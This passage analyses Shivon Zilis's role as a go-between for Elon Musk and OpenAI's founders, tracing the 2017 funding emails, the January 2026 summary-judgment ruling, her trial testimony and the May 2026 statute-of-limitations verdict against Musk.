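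The talks broke down on 20 September. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence. Musk added Zilis to the thread when he replied. He told the others either to do something on their own or to continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they made "a firm commitment to stay". The next day Altman, also copying Zilis, replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

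On 22 September, Zilis emailed Musk more of the founders' response, reporting that Brockman wanted to keep the nonprofit and that Altman was also happy with it and "continuing to support it". Musk's lawyers relied on this email and on Altman's message of 21 September for their fraud claim.

Musk doesn't seem to have treated these assurances as the commitment he had asked for. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in early October that he still wanted them to "commit" to the nonprofit, which meant giving him two more board seats, agreeing not to quit for a certain period and signing a promise not to recruit OpenAI's staff. They never accepted these terms. She also told them that Musk might still consider a for-profit company with them in another six to nine months. OpenAI wrote this account during the litigation, so it deserves some caution,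 but if it is accurate, Zilis was passing on Musk's position to the founders.

She also appears in Brockman's private notes, which became Musk's best evidence against him. On 6 November 2017, Brockman wrote that he could not say "we are committed to the non-profit", because if they converted three months later "then it was a lie". In a longer extract that OpenAI published, he recorded Zilis asking how they would "raise the billions in the non-profit" and adding that Musk would not risk his own money on it because he would not give up on Mars.

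OpenAI argued from the fuller notes that the founders' preference for a for-profit was "not a secret" and that they had shared it with Musk and his key staff. The notes partly support this, since Brockman was discussing the nonprofit's funding problem with Zilis, Musk's liaison. But he also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and nothing in the extract suggests he told her this.

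### After Musk left the board

Musk copied Zilis on his email of 31 January 2018, in which he told the founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman copied her on his reply, which included the aim to "try our best to remain a non-profit". OpenAI published the exchange to show why Musk left. Musk's side could cite Brockman's reply as another assurance.

According to KRDO, when Musk resigned in February, Zilis texted him to ask whether he preferred her to "stay close and friendly with OpenAI to keep info flowing" or to begin to disassociate. She wrote that the "trust game" was about to get tricky and that she wanted guidance on "how to do right by you". Musk told her to stay close.

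This text is the strongest evidence for OpenAI's argument that she was Musk's informant. She was still advising OpenAI, yet she left the choice to Musk and asked how to serve his interests. OpenAI's lawyers could also connect the text to emails from the same period in which Musk considered hiring several OpenAI employees for Tesla, since information from inside OpenAI would have helped him do that.

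A more innocent reading is that Zilis was trying to stay on good terms with both sides, which would have been reasonable. Musk had agreed to keep donating to OpenAI and advising it, and he paid its rent until 2020. The founders knew she worked for him, and they needed someone who could reach him. But her remark about trust suggests she expected the arrangement to become harder to defend, and an adviser worried about that should have raised it with OpenAI as well as Musk.

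Later messages show that Musk remained interested in OpenAI. On 26 December 2018, he copied Zilis on an email telling the founders that several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI cited the email to argue that Musk knew it could not survive on donations. At trial, its lawyers also produced documents showing that Musk knew about the for-profit subsidiary and considered investing in it. He declined but said he was "supportive in spirit".

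By October 2022 Zilis was a director of OpenAI, and the published texts from that month show her helping Altman deal with Musk. On 23 October, Altman shared a message from Musk and asked what she suggested. She said it was unclear whether Musk was unhappy about having no stock or about OpenAI's direction, recalled that he had declined stock before, and advised Altman not to text back immediately. That evening Altman sent her a draft reply that defended the capped-profit structure and offered Musk equity again.

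OpenAI published these texts to show that Musk had turned down a stake. They also show Altman using her knowledge of Musk for OpenAI's benefit, which complicates the company's description of her as an informant. OpenAI acknowledged this in January 2026, writing that she "helped us navigate Elon's moods" while she was on the board. The founders evidently found her closeness to Musk useful for several years, even if they did not know everything she was telling him.

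### The January 2026 ruling

In October 2025, OpenAI asked Gonzalez Rogers for summary judgment, which a judge can grant without a trial when the evidence leaves no real dispute about the important facts. In its motion, OpenAI (2025) called the email of 22 September a "second-hand report" "filtered through Shivon Zilis". It argued that the statements were at most "expressions of present feeling" and that neither Altman nor Brockman had made a promise that could support a fraud claim.

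The judge denied the OpenAI defendants' motion for summary judgment on 15 January 2026. In her ruling, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, she cited the assurances that Altman and Brockman gave through Zilis, Altman's direct email to Musk, and Brockman's notes. She thought a jury could read the notes as evidence that Brockman meant to deceive Musk about the nonprofit. By themselves, the assurances given through Zilis show only that the two men said they supported the nonprofit, but Brockman's notes, written about six weeks later, gave Musk's lawyers a reason to doubt that Brockman had meant it.

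OpenAI's point about second-hand evidence was stronger for Brockman than for Altman. Altman had written much the same thing to Musk directly, so Zilis's email added little against him. But of the two September messages, only her email attributed any assurance to Brockman.

In describing the email, the judge called Zilis "an OpenAI board member and Musk employee". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) also called her Brockman's "fellow board member", but she was still only an adviser in 2017. The judge wrote that Brockman gave his assurance "via email to Shivon Zilis", while OpenAI and Bloomberg both describe a report from Zilis to Musk. Neither error hurts Musk's argument. If anything, her real position helps it, because Brockman and Altman would have expected Musk's liaison to pass on what they told her.

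In the same ruling, Gonzalez Rogers confirmed that Musk could sue as a donor. She said California law applied to that claim, even though OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, because OpenAI had its main office, activities and charitable assets in California. She had not discussed Delaware law when she dismissed Zilis's own claims in 2025.

The judge left the question of fraud to a jury, but Musk dropped the fraud claims days before the trial. Mekelburg and Burnson (2026), in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, reported that the remaining claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, the claim that the defendants had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense. The email could still help show what Musk and the founders had understood about his donations, but the jury no longer had to decide whether it contained a deliberate lie.

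### Her testimony

Zilis testified on 6 May 2026, the seventh day of the trial. She described herself as a go-between for people who were "kind of bad at speaking together sometimes" (Fortune, 2026). She said that during the 2017 talks she often told Musk and Sam Teller, another of his employees, about her conversations with the other founders. She called the end of the talks a "weird halfway breakup". She said the other three accepted the nonprofit structure but remained interested in a for-profit company that could attract investors.

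Under questioning by Musk's lawyers, Zilis said the founders had discussed many ways of raising money, including giving Musk a majority stake, but had never discussed replacing the nonprofit with a for-profit corporation. Her testimony let Musk argue that he had supported a for-profit company only alongside the charity. Notes of a September 2017 call, published by OpenAI, partly support her account. In them, Musk talks about a transition to a for-profit company but says he "would not shut down the non-profit", which should continue "in some form". OpenAI later adopted a fairly similar structure, so the notes help its case at least as much as Musk's.

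Local News Matters reports that Zilis acknowledged sometimes telling Musk and Teller what was happening at OpenAI after Musk left the board. But she said she did not discuss her OpenAI work with him while she was a director. Her text about keeping "info flowing" doesn't contradict this, because she probably joined the board about two years after sending it. It does make her denial harder to take on trust, since Musk had asked her to stay close and she was still working for him.

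OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy cross-examined Zilis at length and repeatedly compared her answers with her earlier deposition. Her most useful concession for OpenAI was that she did not know of any promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit or not to create a for-profit subsidiary. She had written the 22 September email herself, so she would have had good reason to say so if she had understood it as reporting a binding promise. Her answer fits OpenAI's view that Altman and Brockman had described what they wanted at the time. It doesn't settle Musk's trust claim, which depended on the terms of his gifts, because he could have agreed those terms without her.

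Eddy also took Zilis through evidence that Brockman and Sutskever had never accepted Musk's request to stay for two years and not recruit OpenAI's employees if they left. Eddy then turned to emails about hiring for Tesla, to support the founders' claim that Musk was planning a rival AI laboratory there. Zilis generally accepted what the documents said but offered to "put them in context". Luciano-Adams similarly reports that Zilis suggested the recruiting documents needed more nuance.

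Both sides were somewhat selective about when they treated her as reliable. OpenAI dismissed her reports of the founders' assurances as second-hand, but relied on her role as a channel to argue that Musk had stayed informed. Musk's lawyers needed her to have conveyed the assurances accurately, but argued that he had not learned enough from anyone to sue before 2023.

### What Musk knew, and when

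The flow of information mattered because of the statute of limitations, the deadline for suing. Under California's discovery rule, the time limit can start running when a plaintiff discovers the wrong or has reason to. In January, the judge had put the limit for unjust enrichment at two years. Musk filed his federal suit in August 2024, so that claim was late if he had discovered the wrong, or had reason to, before August 2022.

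Musk said he discovered the problem only in 2023, when OpenAI announced its $10 billion deal with Microsoft. His lawyers argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and told him little about the extent of the change. OpenAI pointed to much earlier dates. Musk had testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled". Altman sent him a term sheet for OpenAI LP on 31 August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019.

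The judge also wrote in January that "those close to Musk received intel on OpenAI's plans" before the 2019 launch. She did not name Zilis, but Zilis's testimony helps explain how such information could have reached him. Zilis admitted passing information to Musk between 2017 and the start of her board term, well before August 2022. Even if she told him nothing as a director, that would not help his case regarding what he had learned earlier.

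However, OpenAI could make most of this argument without her. Altman had sent the key documents directly to Musk, and in September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The evidence discussed during her cross-examination mainly made it harder to believe that Musk had overlooked those documents, because it showed that he had considered investing in the subsidiary.

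Musk's best answer was that knowing about a for-profit subsidiary is different from knowing what the nonprofit had transferred to it. In January, the judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the profit cap or that the nonprofit had transferred "substantially all" of its assets. That was enough for the judge to leave the timing of the fraud and unjust enrichment claims to a jury. None of the trial reports describes Zilis telling Musk either of these things.

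### The verdict and the planned appeal

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Michigan Public (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and threw out the case. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding".

The finding covered both remaining claims. According to The Decoder (2026), the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about the statute of limitations, so they did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust or whether Microsoft had helped them. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that they did not reach OpenAI's "unclean hands" defence, under which Musk's own misconduct would have counted against his claims. OpenAI had based that defence on Musk's efforts to hire its employees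 for a rival business, so the jury never ruled on the conduct that Eddy had questioned Zilis about.

Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW. Musk then announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he said the only question was "WHEN" Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves, which was the question he had just lost on.

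An appeal on this point would be difficult. In Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, law professor Shubha Ghosh says such rulings can be appealed only in "a very rare circumstance", because the deadline is usually a clear rule. Here it was less clear, since it depended on what Musk should have realised and when. But that is largely a question of fact, and appeals courts are generally reluctant to overturn factual findings.
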